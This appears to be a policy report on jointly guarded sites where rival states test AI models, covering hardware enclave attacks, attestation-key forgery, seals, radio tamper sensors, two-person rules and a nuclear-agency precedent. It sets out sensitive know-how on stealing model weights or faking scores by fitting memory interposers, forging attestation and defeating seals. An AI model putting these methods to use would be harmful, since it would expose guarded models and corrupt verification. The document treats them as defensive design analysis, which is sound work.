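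Older chips below the legal limits might be a way around this. Testing a model takes much less computing than training it, so speed matters less than memory. The 1-terabyte model would need at least 32 chips with 32 gigabytes each. These chips generally lack enclaves, so the building and its guards would have to provide more of the protection.

Export controls could also help an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that these controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to cooperate for verification to work.

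The host's own export rules can hold up equipment leaving the country. In December 2019, with press reports about Crypto AG expected, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the general export licences of the firm's successor companies. In June 2020 the government put off their individual licence applications indefinitely. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found no legal justification for the suspension and thought it was apparently meant to avoid bad publicity. A host agreement should therefore give both states a right to remove their equipment without needing an ordinary export licence.

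### Choosing a kind of host

There is too little evidence to rank individual countries. Nobody has run a test site of this type, and the best-documented betrayal by a neutral state became public only because journalists obtained a secret history. However, some broad types of host have different weaknesses.

| Kind of host | Reason to choose it | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state with a long tradition of neutrality | Experience with foreign missions and a reputation to protect | Secret cooperation between its intelligence service and one rival |
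| A close partner of one rival | That rival may accept it quickly, and it may already have suitable data centres | Collusion or pressure, and the other rival's distrust |
| A state with large AI ambitions and ties to both | Plenty of power, money and skilled engineers | It may want the weights or the questions for itself |
| A small state without an AI industry | Little direct use for a stolen model | Easy to pressure, and possibly short of power and specialists |

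An international organization could run the building in any of these countries. Both rivals would then have a say in its management, but the local government would still control the streets, the airport and usually the power lines.

The rivals could also prefer a host with a lot to lose. A country that earns money and influence from hosting international bodies would suffer badly if it were caught stealing from one, so even a modest chance of discovery might deter it. Switzerland had a neutral reputation to lose. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation observes that other states have little reason to feel threatened by Switzerland and that firms there benefit from its neutral image, which is why foreign intelligence services may want to use those firms as cover.

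## Attacks that require opening the machine, and seals that reveal them

A host can defeat an enclave with inexpensive equipment. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and in one case less than 50 euros. Each attack requires somebody to open the server and fit a device inside it, which is much harder when guards from both states are watching. Seals, cameras and sensors extend this protection to times when the room is empty, but most of them only reveal a break-in afterwards.

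### A device in the memory slot

While an enclave runs, much of its data sits in memory modules plugged into slots on the server's main circuit board. The processor encrypts the data before sending it there. The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can record or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

Researchers had attacked this connection before. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, published by Lee, Jung and colleagues in 2020, showed that an attacker who watches which memory addresses a processor uses can learn an enclave's secrets without decrypting anything. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which made such attacks look like a distant problem. Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated in *TEE.fail*. They built their device from second-hand parts,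 using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built the cheapest of the three devices, Battering RAM. A team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and, a few weeks later, TEE.fail.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | Servers affected | What the attacker can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under 50 euros | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Read and alter an enclave's memory |
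| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Extract the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with the newer DDR5 memory | Extract secret keys, including Intel's attestation keys |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the working time at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, perhaps counting only the time to fit the device. A fire crew with ten minutes alone in the building could do a lot of harm. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A host normally has that control, but at a shared site both states would have agreed on the software, so the crew would also have to get past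 it.

Battering RAM is especially hard for inspectors to detect. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the device's inventors as saying that it behaves normally until somebody flips a switch, so it can pass a server's startup checks. KU Leuven warns that anybody with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. If the case has no seal, inspectors might find nothing unusual unless they open the server and look.

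Software updates can't fix the underlying weakness. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognize repetitions. An older Intel enclave for consumer computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. According to Chuang and colleagues, the newer design raised the amount of memory an enclave can protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 paper on how organizations can vouch for their own machines, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic in 2026. It also stresses that an attacker must install the device on the machine itself.

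### One stolen key and many forged reports

Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel machine that had passed every check as genuine and fully updated. With this key they could sign a report for software running without any enclave. According to the forum post, they also forged a report with nonsense software fingerprints, and it verified at Intel's highest trust level.

The same key undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. An Nvidia chip signs its own attestation, but a user also relies on the processor's enclave to confirm that the chip belongs to the same machine. Once Chuang and colleagues could fake the processor's report, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran unprotected AI software that passed Nvidia's checks, without having to break into the Nvidia chip. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot also paired an Intel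 processor with an Nvidia chip, so a dishonest host of a similar test could try the same trick.

Sealing the 100 servers at the site is therefore not enough. The host could buy another server of the same model, open it in its own laboratory, and use its key to answer in place of the sealed machines. The two states have to keep a list of the processors at the site and reject reports from any other, so that an attacker must open one of the machines they are guarding. Chuang and colleagues propose such a list for commercial users.

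Intel has also published a scheme in which a server's operator signs a statement that they control a particular processor. At a shared site, both states could sign for every machine and withdraw their signatures if they found a broken seal. The forum post calls the scheme the most important near-term development in this area, but says the tools for it were not yet available.

### What the chip makers promise

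Intel and AMD don't claim to stop these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are "out of scope" for its server enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected products as the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and Xeon 6.

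In an earlier statement on Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not prevent the attacker from altering data or replaying old data. Some newer processors have an additional check that helps against devices like Battering RAM, which redirect memory traffic. But those processors are on Intel's list of products affected by TEE.fail, which only has to read the traffic.

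Intel advises anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner physically protects it. Two rival states sharing a machine would have to provide that protection themselves.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service would not announce such an attack and an unsealed server might show no sign of it.

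### Reading the chip itself

Even a perfect fix for memory encryption would not stop a slower and more expensive attack, in which a specialist laboratory opens a chip's packaging and examines its circuits with electron microscopes, fine probes and ion beams. Chip companies use these tools to find manufacturing faults. One instrument can cost more than a million dollars, but some laboratories rent them out by the hour.

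In principle, such a laboratory could read the secret numbers that the chip maker burned in at the factory, or tap signals that never leave the chip. It might also be the only way to read data in an AI chip's own memory, because a chip like the H100 has its memory in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer.

To extract a chip's secrets, an attacker would have to remove the chip and keep it for days or longer, and the work often damages or destroys it. Sole custody makes this easy, because the host can report the chip as broken and fit a new one. Under joint custody, the attacker would have to get a listed chip past two sets of guards and explain its absence at the next inspection. A state can practise on as many chips of the same type as it can buy, but each chip has its own secrets, so the state eventually needs one from the site.

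### How to seal a server rack

A seal can be physically weak, as long as it is very hard to open and close again, or to replace with a copy, without leaving a difference an inspector can see.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses seals with random patterns that are hard to reproduce. One type is a loop of many thin optical fibres. When an inspector closes the loop, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shining through the rest makes a pattern that the inspector photographs. Two states could run such a loop through the doors of a rack and each keep a photograph. At the next visit, they would compare the pattern with their photographs and check the loop and the rack for damage.

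Ordinary seals have a poor record. Beginning in the 1990s, Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 designs. One practised person with cheap tools could open most of them and restore or replace them undetected within minutes. Many of the attacks had simple remedies, such as training inspectors to look for particular marks. By choosing good seals and inspecting them carefully, a state could do much better than a shipping company, but its rival could buy the same seals and practise on them for a year, which is far more preparation than a cargo thief would manage.

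The states would also need a strict record of repairs. Servers break down, and every repair requires breaking a seal. If the record is kept carelessly, a state that wants to cheat can hide an intrusion among the repairs. Each seal therefore needs a unique identifier, and both states should have someone present whenever a seal is replaced.

Inspectors cannot save much time by checking only a sample of the seals. An attacker may need only one signing key, and so may need to open only one of the 100 servers. If the inspectors check 20 servers' seals at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of including the server that was opened. It's better to check every seal, and to use fewer seals by putting them on racks instead of individual servers. With four servers to a rack, 25 racks with front and back doors would need 50 seals.

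### Enclosures that detect drilling

An attacker can bypass a seal on the door by cutting a small hole in the side. Some security devices therefore have a mesh of fine conducting wires around their circuits. If a drill breaks a wire, the device erases its cryptographic keys.

IBM makes cryptographic modules of this type, with extra sensors for voltage and temperature. One of them, the IBM 4767, is a plug-in computer card rated at the highest of the four security levels in the US government's standard. Such a card could store the owner state's 256-bit key, but it could not run a 1-terabyte model, and the key would have to leave the card's protection when the servers decrypt the weights.

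According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), nobody makes the mesh big enough for a server because it is expensive and difficult to manufacture, and at that size ageing and temperature changes make it unreliable. A mesh also cannot be closed again after someone opens it for a repair. Cheaper devices have only a switch under the lid, which a skilled attacker may be able to avoid.

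### Cameras and laser curtains

Cameras can show who opened a rack and when. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material when no inspector is there, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests similar methods for checking AI chips abroad. It also describes a "laser curtain" from nuclear verification, which combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around a guarded object. To make the room appear undisturbed, an intruder would have to deceive both the cameras and the scanners consistently.

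Cameras would be a bigger problem for two rival states than for the chip inspectors. If the footage leaves the building, it can carry secrets. A 1-megabyte image has room for 31,250 copies of the decryption key, and a rigged camera could hide the key in slight changes of brightness. If the footage stays in the building, a state without guards there can't see it until its next visit. The states could let inspectors watch the recordings on site and send out only a brief all-clear, preferably when no decrypted weights are in the machines.

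### Radio signals inside a server case

Instead of using a mesh, Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case and measure how radio waves travel between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a needle, an extra circuit or an open lid changes what the receiver picks up. The system compares each measurement with one taken when the case was known to be intact. If the difference is too large, it raises an alarm, and the computer can erase its secrets.

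To test this, the team had a robot push needles through hundreds of small holes in the lid:

- In an empty metal box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside.
- In a running server, with fans and changing temperatures, the team used a thicker needle of 1 millimetre and pushed it in 40 millimetres. They report reliable detection over 10 days, although at a few moments the readings with and without a needle still overlapped.

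An interposer is much larger than these needles, and installing one means opening the case, which affects the signal even more. The method could therefore work well against attacks like TEE.fail. The states could also open the server for a repair and then take a new reference measurement. A measurement takes about a quarter of a second with laboratory equipment. Radio chips that cost less than $5 also worked satisfactorily, though somewhat less accurately.

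The main weakness is uneven coverage. Of the 170 places where the robot could reach into the server, about 50 were in a region the antennas covered poorly. The underside of the main circuit board was probably exposed too. More antennas would help, but the designer has to know where an attacker might go in.

The system also needs a battery. Somebody could tamper with the monitor while it is off, so any loss of power counts as a possible break-in. And both states would have to accept a radio transmitter inside a machine that holds their secrets.

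Some of the same researchers later assumed a better-informed attacker, who has copied or simulated the machine, knows what the normal signal looks like, and can transmit a false one (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*). This seems realistic for a state that can buy an identical server. Their defense is a panel inside the case with 64 small reflectors, each with two settings. The defender keeps changing the settings, so the attacker doesn't know which signal to imitate.

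The panel also helps the system detect needles using less radio spectrum. The original system used 7 gigahertz, which may conflict with radio regulations. The 2025 team tried 250 needle positions in a desktop computer and missed none with the full 7 gigahertz. With only 20 megahertz, they missed 77 per cent at one of the better frequencies. Random settings of the panel reduced the misses at that frequency to between 36 and 70 per cent, and the team found a way to choose better settings without knowing where the needle would go in. A shared site in a shielded building might not need to limit its use of spectrum, since little of the signal would get out.

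Neither team tested a server with eight AI chips. Its fans and heat would disturb the measurements much more than those of the older server Staat and colleagues used. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on the real equipment before two states relied on it.

### Radio signals in a whole room

The same principle can protect a room. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) present a system designed for stored nuclear warheads, where the inspecting country may be allowed only one visit. They mention data centres as another possible use.

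Their prototype stood in a steel container 6 metres long, which held empty steel drums, two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. For any combination of mirror angles, the radio signal between the antennas has a different pattern, which also depends on everything else in the room. An inspection works like this:

1. The inspector installs the mirrors and antennas and seals the room. The inspector then measures the signal for a large number of random mirror settings and keeps this list secret.
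2. From abroad, the inspector regularly sends the host one of the settings from the list. The host turns the mirrors accordingly and has to return the measured signal quickly.
3. The inspector compares the answer with the one on the list and never uses that setting again. Additional settings that are not on the list serve as decoys, because the host can't tell them apart.

The host can answer correctly only if the room is still as the inspector left it. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre changed the signal detectably, and the measurements stayed stable enough over four weeks to tell mirror settings apart. One measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so in about two and a half days an inspector could measure enough settings to ask one question a minute for a year.

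Tobisch and colleagues estimate that a host would need billions of years to measure all the answers in advance, because the 20 mirrors have at least 10<sup>18</sup> usefully different settings. Machine learning is a more serious threat. The team trained a neural network to predict the signal from the mirror angles, and even with a million examples it could not fool the inspector when 16 or more mirrors were moving. Extrapolating from their results, they expect that it could succeed against 20 mirrors with about 11 million examples, which a host could collect in roughly eight weeks.

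A test site would probably operate for longer than eight weeks. The states could add mirrors, which makes learning harder, or visit regularly and rearrange the room.

The method seems best suited to hardware in storage, such as spare servers or the whole site between tests. Unlike steel drums, running servers have fans and need people to walk among them to replace broken parts. A rigged device could also hide a decryption key in its answers, because each answer consists of 100 measurements with some tolerance for noise, and the key could go in a few of them. That danger disappears if the machines hold no keys or decrypted weights while the room is monitored this way.

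### Why seals deter a false result better than a theft

Suppose the examining state hosts the test, and inspectors from both states check the seals every morning and evening. One night, after the owner state has released its key, somebody opens a server and copies the decrypted model. Sending 1 terabyte out in 12 hours takes about 185 megabits per second, which an ordinary network cable can carry. The inspectors find the broken seal in the morning, after the thief has already taken the model.

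If somebody tampers with the result instead, the two states can detect it in time by inspecting the seals before they accept the score. If a seal is broken, they repeat the test on other machines.

Seals therefore have to be more reliable to deter theft than to deter falsification. If a state would gain half as much from cheating as it would lose if caught, the seals must reveal more than a third of falsification attempts and more than half of thefts.

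Both states can reduce the risk of theft by inspecting every seal just before the owner releases its key. The weights are still encrypted at that point, so the states can discover an interposer fitted during the previous weeks before it can copy them. The thief then has to break in during the test itself, which may last only hours for 5,000 questions, and guards can watch the racks continuously for that long. The inspection doesn't help against a device that was in the server before the first seal went on.

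An enclosure that erases its keys automatically can do more than a seal, since it might act before the thief has finished. Even three minutes is enough time for 720 radio measurements at one every quarter of a second. The drawback is false alarms. If each of the 100 servers had one false alarm in ten years, the site would average ten a year, and a week-long test would have roughly a one in six chance of being interrupted. Less sensitive settings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more intruders.

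None of these devices can detect an attack that leaves the case closed. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Inspectors could find every seal intact after such an attack, so the states also have to control who may load software onto the machines.

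## Two-person rules and shared keys

Even a well-sealed server needs repairs and new software, and whoever does that work could tamper with it. Under joint custody, guards from both states have to watch the work. The US military has a similar rule for nuclear weapons, and the organization that manages the internet's most important signing key has a more elaborate one. Both rules depend on most of the people involved being honest, and neither rival can count on that from the other's guards.

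### The rule for nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, amended 2021) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to notice incorrect or unauthorized actions.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out who may form a pair. Each member must:

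- hold a certificate from the military's personnel reliability program,
- know the safety and security requirements of the task,
- be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect or unauthorized act,
- have completed the training, and
- have an assignment to that particular task.

The Air Force calls the area around the weapon a no-lone zone. Both people must stay until other authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. A violation occurs if one person alone had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering took place. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if the colleague had no such opportunity.

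The guards who control the entrance don't count towards the pair inside. Anyone who does not qualify, such as an outside repairer, needs two qualified escorts. Some storage rooms have two locks, and no one person may be able to open both.

At allied bases that store American weapons, the host country's personnel can also be part of a two-person team if their government screens them to an equivalent standard. The United States remains the sole custodian, so this is still far from joint custody. The Department of Defense allows its personnel to depart from most safety rules in an emergency, but they may not give up US custody without a valid order.

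### How ICANN guards the internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps this key in two facilities, one in California and one in Virginia. Every quarter, PTI holds a ceremony to sign the keys that the system will use in the following quarter.

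IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides control among four roles. IANA is the name under which PTI does this work.

| Role | What the person holds | How many must take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that fits all the safe deposit boxes | One |
| Internal witness | Nothing, but confirms that the others followed the procedure | One |
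| Safe controller | The combination to one of two safes | One for each safe |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box | Three out of seven |

The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and don't work for ICANN or PTI. A normal ceremony goes like this:

1. PTI's staff write a script in advance. The administrator and the witness enter the ceremony room together, and neither may stay there alone.
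2. They escort the safe controllers into the safe room. One controller opens the safe with the signing device, and another opens the safe with the deposit boxes.
3. Three crypto officers open their boxes. Each box needs the officer's key and the administrator's guard key. It contains the officer's credentials in a tamper-evident bag.
4. The officers use their credentials to activate the signing device.
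5. The team loads the signing request and checks that it is genuine. One way is for someone from Verisign, the company that sent it, to read out its hash over a loudspeaker phone.
6. The device signs the request. The team saves the result and deactivates the device.
7. The staff seal whatever has to leave the room in tamper-evident bags while the witness watches.

PTI held a ceremony in California on 12 August 2026 and also destroyed two old signing devices there. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists the published materials, which include footage from three audit cameras, the device logs, the proposed script, and a copy annotated during the event, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff who deliberately break the security rules face disciplinary action and can lose their jobs.

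PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) claims that if 5 per cent of insiders are dishonest, the chance of finding a group of them able to misuse the key is below one in a million. The claim is easy to check for the signing device. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38 per cent. If two people are eligible for each of the other four positions, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75 per cent per position. Multiplying all five probabilities gives about one in three million.

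The multiplication is valid only if the insiders become dishonest independently of each other. A government can give all its guards the same order, so seven guards from one state would offer its rival no more protection than one.

A shared test site also could not be as public as a root-key ceremony. Almost everything in the ceremony can be public except the key and the credentials, but a camera in a test room might film the model's answers or the questions.

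### Splitting a key between rivals

Rules like "three out of seven" also work for secrets. To split a secret number s among seven people so that any three can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers a and b and forms the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx². It gives the first person f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any three of these points determine the curve, and s is the curve's value at zero. If the computer does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, two people together learn nothing about s, because every possible s has a curve that fits their two points.

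Rivals would have to choose the threshold carefully. If each state had three shares, the host had one, and any four were enough, either state could act with the host and exclude the other. A safer rule requires two of three officials from the owner state and two of three from the examining state. Each state can then replace a sick official, but cannot act without its rival.

Another weakness of reassembling a key is that a rigged machine could copy it once it is whole. It would be better if the machine required a separate digital signature from each state before loading software or releasing a score, so that no shared key ever exists. Each state would keep its own decryption key to itself, the owner state for its weights and the examining state for its questions.

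Split keys and double signatures only control what a machine does when it works as designed. They can't stop a technician from physically tampering with it, so the site still needs guards.

### When the second guard works for a rival

The two-person rule works because an attacker has to compromise both people. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of compromising any given guard through bribery, blackmail or deception. If two guards serve the same state and the outcomes are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent.

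If each rival supplies one guard, each state has to assume that the other's guard is hostile, so its protection rests on its own guard alone. That guard fails 2 per cent of the time, 50 times as often as a pair of guards from the same state. To get back to the pair's rate of 0.04 per cent, each state has to send two guards of its own.

The two guards are unlikely to be fully independent. They may share a commander, a hotel and a grievance about pay. If one in ten suborned guards has a partner who is also suborned, the pair fails 0.2 per cent of the time. That is five times the rate for fully independent guards, but a tenth of the rate for one guard.

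Extra guards also make it harder to get everybody into the room at once. If each state's team is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, both are available 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so joint access is blocked 9.75 per cent of the time, or about 36 days a year. The table extends this calculation to individual guards, assuming each is unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

| Each state's rule | Chance that its own guards fail | Time when joint access is blocked |
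| --- | --- | --- |
| One guard, no substitute | 2% | 9.75% |
| Two guards, no substitute | 0.04% | 18.5% |
| Any two from a pool of four | Up to 0.23% | 0.1% |

Substitutes solve most of the availability problem, but they give the attacker more people to try to suborn. The chance that at least two of the four are suborned is 0.23 per cent, and the attacker then only has to wait until two of them are on duty together.

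The risk that two guards are suborned grows with the number of guards. Eight guards working 42 hours a week can staff two posts day and night, and the chance that at least two of them are suborned is about 1 per cent. If they always work in the same four pairs, the chance that at least one pair has both members suborned is 0.16 per cent. However, guards in fixed pairs have time to become friends, which makes them less independent.

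A pool of substitutes only helps with illness and delayed flights. It doesn't help if the host refuses visas to a whole team or a government orders its guards to stay away.

### A repair, from request to resealing

Suppose a memory module fails in one of the 100 servers. Borrowing from the Air Force and from PTI, the repair could go like this:

1. The site's operator sends both states a request that names the server, the faulty part, the tools and the seals it needs to cut. Both approve a script for the visit.
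2. The servers in that rack erase their keys and decrypted weights and shut down.
3. Two guards from each state enter with the technician. Both teams check the seals against their photographs.
4. The teams cut the seals together. The technician removes the module and fits a spare that both states have already accepted. One guard from each state watches the technician's hands, while the other follows the script and counts the tools and parts.
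5. If anything unexpected happens, the technician stops. Both teams have to agree on a change and write it into the script before the work continues.
6. Both teams seal the faulty module in a bag, which stays at the site in case it contains data or evidence of tampering.
7. The teams photograph the inside of the server and close the rack, and each team fits a seal of its own. Each reports the new seal's number to a colleague elsewhere.
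8. The server restarts and produces a new attestation report. Both states check it, sign the annotated script and take a copy.

Step 4 requires continuous watching. Fitting an interposer can take minutes, but an attacker could bring a memory module with one already attached and presumably swap it in within seconds.

Spare seals need guarding too, because an intruder who has one and can alter the records can replace a cut seal. In one procedure for missile sites, the U.S. Air Force issues seals to the maintenance team daily and forbids leaving unused ones at the site. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction it has since replaced, also barred the people who stored the seals from installing them.

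If a team finds a broken seal, both Air Force texts require the team to keep control of the system, investigate, and reseal it only once they are sure it is intact. Two rival states may never be sure that a server is intact, and replacing it would often be simpler.

### Fire, illness and a guard who can't follow the work

The Air Force permits exceptions to the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, and it requires a report afterwards. War-plan exercises don't count as emergencies. A test site could likewise exclude drills from its exceptions, so that the host can't use a fire drill to clear the building.

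In a fire, nobody should have to wait for a second signature. The doors must open from the inside, and firefighters must be able to enter. The alarm should erase the keys automatically, because a guard who has to press a button may be unconscious, bribed or coerced.

If a guard collapses during a repair, paramedics have to come in. A state with two guards still has one to watch them, although its risk rises from 0.04 per cent to 2 per cent until a replacement arrives. That guard should follow the Air Force's rule and stay until somebody takes over or the teams have closed and sealed the rack. A state that sent only one guard has nobody left to watch, so the work has to stop.

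Faking an illness would also be a good way to get a memory card past the exit search. The agreement could let one of the other state's guards ride in the ambulance and be present when hospital staff remove the patient's clothes.

A more common problem is a guard who can't judge the technician's work. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires each person to have technical knowledge of the task and to be "in a position to detect" mistakes. An ordinary soldier standing a metre from an open server may not be able to tell an interposer from a normal part.

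The states could send engineers as guards, but engineers who can recognize an attack can probably carry one out. For a similar reason, the Air Force bars people with access to Sigma 14 from two-person teams. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information on how someone could get around the controls against unauthorized use of a weapon. Rival states can't adopt such a ban, since each needs its own experts in the room. They could instead forbid guards to touch the equipment.

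The two states could also make the technicians' work easier for guards to judge. If technicians replace whole servers and never open one in the test room, a guard only has to check that the right sealed box goes into the right slot. Experts from both states can examine the removed server later, without time pressure. This uses more spare servers but shortens the visits.

### A state that keeps its guard at home

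Joint custody gives each state a veto over every test. A state that expects a bad result can block the test by reporting that its guards are ill. If teams are really unavailable 5 per cent of the time, one absence proves little, but a team would miss three or more of ten visits by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya discusses the same difficulty with technical faults. A state that can pass off cheating as a malfunction is harder to deter, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other state treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies and deciding whether each was error or malice. Such a procedure could also cover missing guards, with a medical certificate or a replacement within two days as the first step.

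Good scheduling would make short absences less harmful. PTI reserves the day after each ceremony as a backup, and IANA's procedure requires the ceremony to be held at least 33 days before the new signatures are needed. In a disaster, PTI can sign for later quarters in advance. An owner state that wants to release a model in June could likewise book its test for April.

Someone still has to decide what happens if the test never takes place. If an untested model counts as approved, the owner state can get approval by keeping its guards at home. If it counts as rejected, the examining state can block any model it dislikes in the same way. The default could therefore go against whichever state's guards failed to appear. The model would stay unapproved if the owner's guards were missing and get provisional approval if the examining state's were. If the host caused the absence, for example by refusing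 visas, neither state should be penalized, and they would have to move the test to another site.

The agreement should not let either state enter alone, even when the other's guards are missing. Otherwise, a state that wanted to be alone with the hardware would only have to delay its rival's guards, which a friendly host could do at the airport.

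## A custodian staffed by both rivals: the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency

Joint custody also needs an office to schedule visits, keep the seal records and find out whether a missing guard was really ill. Two rivals could give this work to an agency they staff together, like the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which Argentina and Brazil have run since the early 1990s. ABACC checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. The material stays in its owner's plants and ABACC never takes possession of it, so the agency is a better model for inspecting a test site than for guarding one.

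### Equal numbers and alternating posts

Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC with a treaty they signed on 18 July 1991. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), written from inside the agency, describes three layers of rules. An annex to the treaty contains the basic rules, such as when controls on a batch of material begin and end, and the countries can change these only by amending the treaty. The second layer is the general procedures, which ABACC's governing commission can update on its own. The third is a technical manual for each plant. An AI testing agency could divide its rules the same way. Its treaty would fix who may enter the building, and a commission could revise the list of approved chips and software without new ratification.

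ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows how evenly the countries share the posts:

- The Commission has two members from each country. It sets guidelines and supervises the staff.
- The Secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, plus 11 support staff. The Secretary and the Deputy Secretary swap roles every year.
- About 100 inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries. Their governments nominate them, the Commission appoints them, and the agency calls them up for individual missions.

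Brazilians inspect only Argentine plants, and Argentines only Brazilian ones. An inspector therefore never has to accuse a colleague or an employer at home.

Each country has two members on the Commission, so neither can outvote the other, but no one can break a tie. If one country cheated, its two commissioners might refuse to say so. An outside check reduces this risk. In December 1991, the two countries and ABACC signed a second agreement, INFCIRC/435, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The text, available from the Centre for International Law as *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires the IAEA to make its own measurements so that it can verify ABACC's findings.

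INFCIRC/435 also protects secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to study the documents on the country's own premises or at ABACC, without taking copies. The two countries can also object, through ABACC, to individual IAEA inspectors. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the IAEA's board considers the matter. A test site would need a similar rule, because a state could otherwise block every test by rejecting all the guards its rival proposes.

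### One inspection, from call-up to report

Suppose that ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to a fuel factory in Argentina. Combining Gonzalez and colleagues' account with the agency's own short description (ABACC), the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The Secretariat calls up the inspectors. They come to ABACC for a briefing on the factory and collect their instruments and metal seals. The factory usually gets some notice, although 17 of the 112 inspections in 2024 were unannounced.
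2. At the factory, they work jointly with IAEA inspectors, and the operator accompanies them throughout. They audit the factory's records against the reports it has filed, then count and identify the items in stock.
3. Following a sampling plan, they weigh items, measure them with portable instruments, and take small samples for a laboratory. They also check and replace seals and review the camera footage.
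4. They write a report that covers any discrepancies and whether the checks were adequate. They hand back the instruments, the unused seals and the seals they removed.
5. The permanent staff evaluate the report a second time, and ABACC informs Argentina's nuclear authority of the conclusions.
6. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, the Secretariat can treat it as an anomaly and report it to the Commission, which informs Argentina. If the Commission finds a breach of the treaty, it informs both countries, and Argentina has to put things right.

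ABACC can also carry out a special inspection if there is a serious discrepancy, according to the NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. Gonzalez and colleagues stress that inspectors' reports must be very detailed, because the inspectors are not permanent staff and someone else will follow up. Guards at a test site would also rotate, so their records would need to be just as detailed.

The number of inspections has grown slowly, from 105 in 2019, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), to 119 in 2025, according to the agency's website (ABACC). The website also lists 98 inspectors, 75 facilities and 45 cameras. The 2024 annual report contains no budget, so the cost of such an agency is hard to judge, but the staff is small. In 2024, 55 inspectors spent 543 days inspecting, or about ten days each.

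Keeping two guards from each state in a test room day and night would take 4,380 eight-hour shifts a year, about eight times what ABACC needed for all its plants. ABACC's workload rises sharply when it has to watch something continuously. From April to September 2024, inspectors had to be present almost all the time while the Angra 2 power station in Brazil moved spent fuel into dry storage. Largely as a result, the total inspection effort rose by nearly 40 per cent over the previous year.

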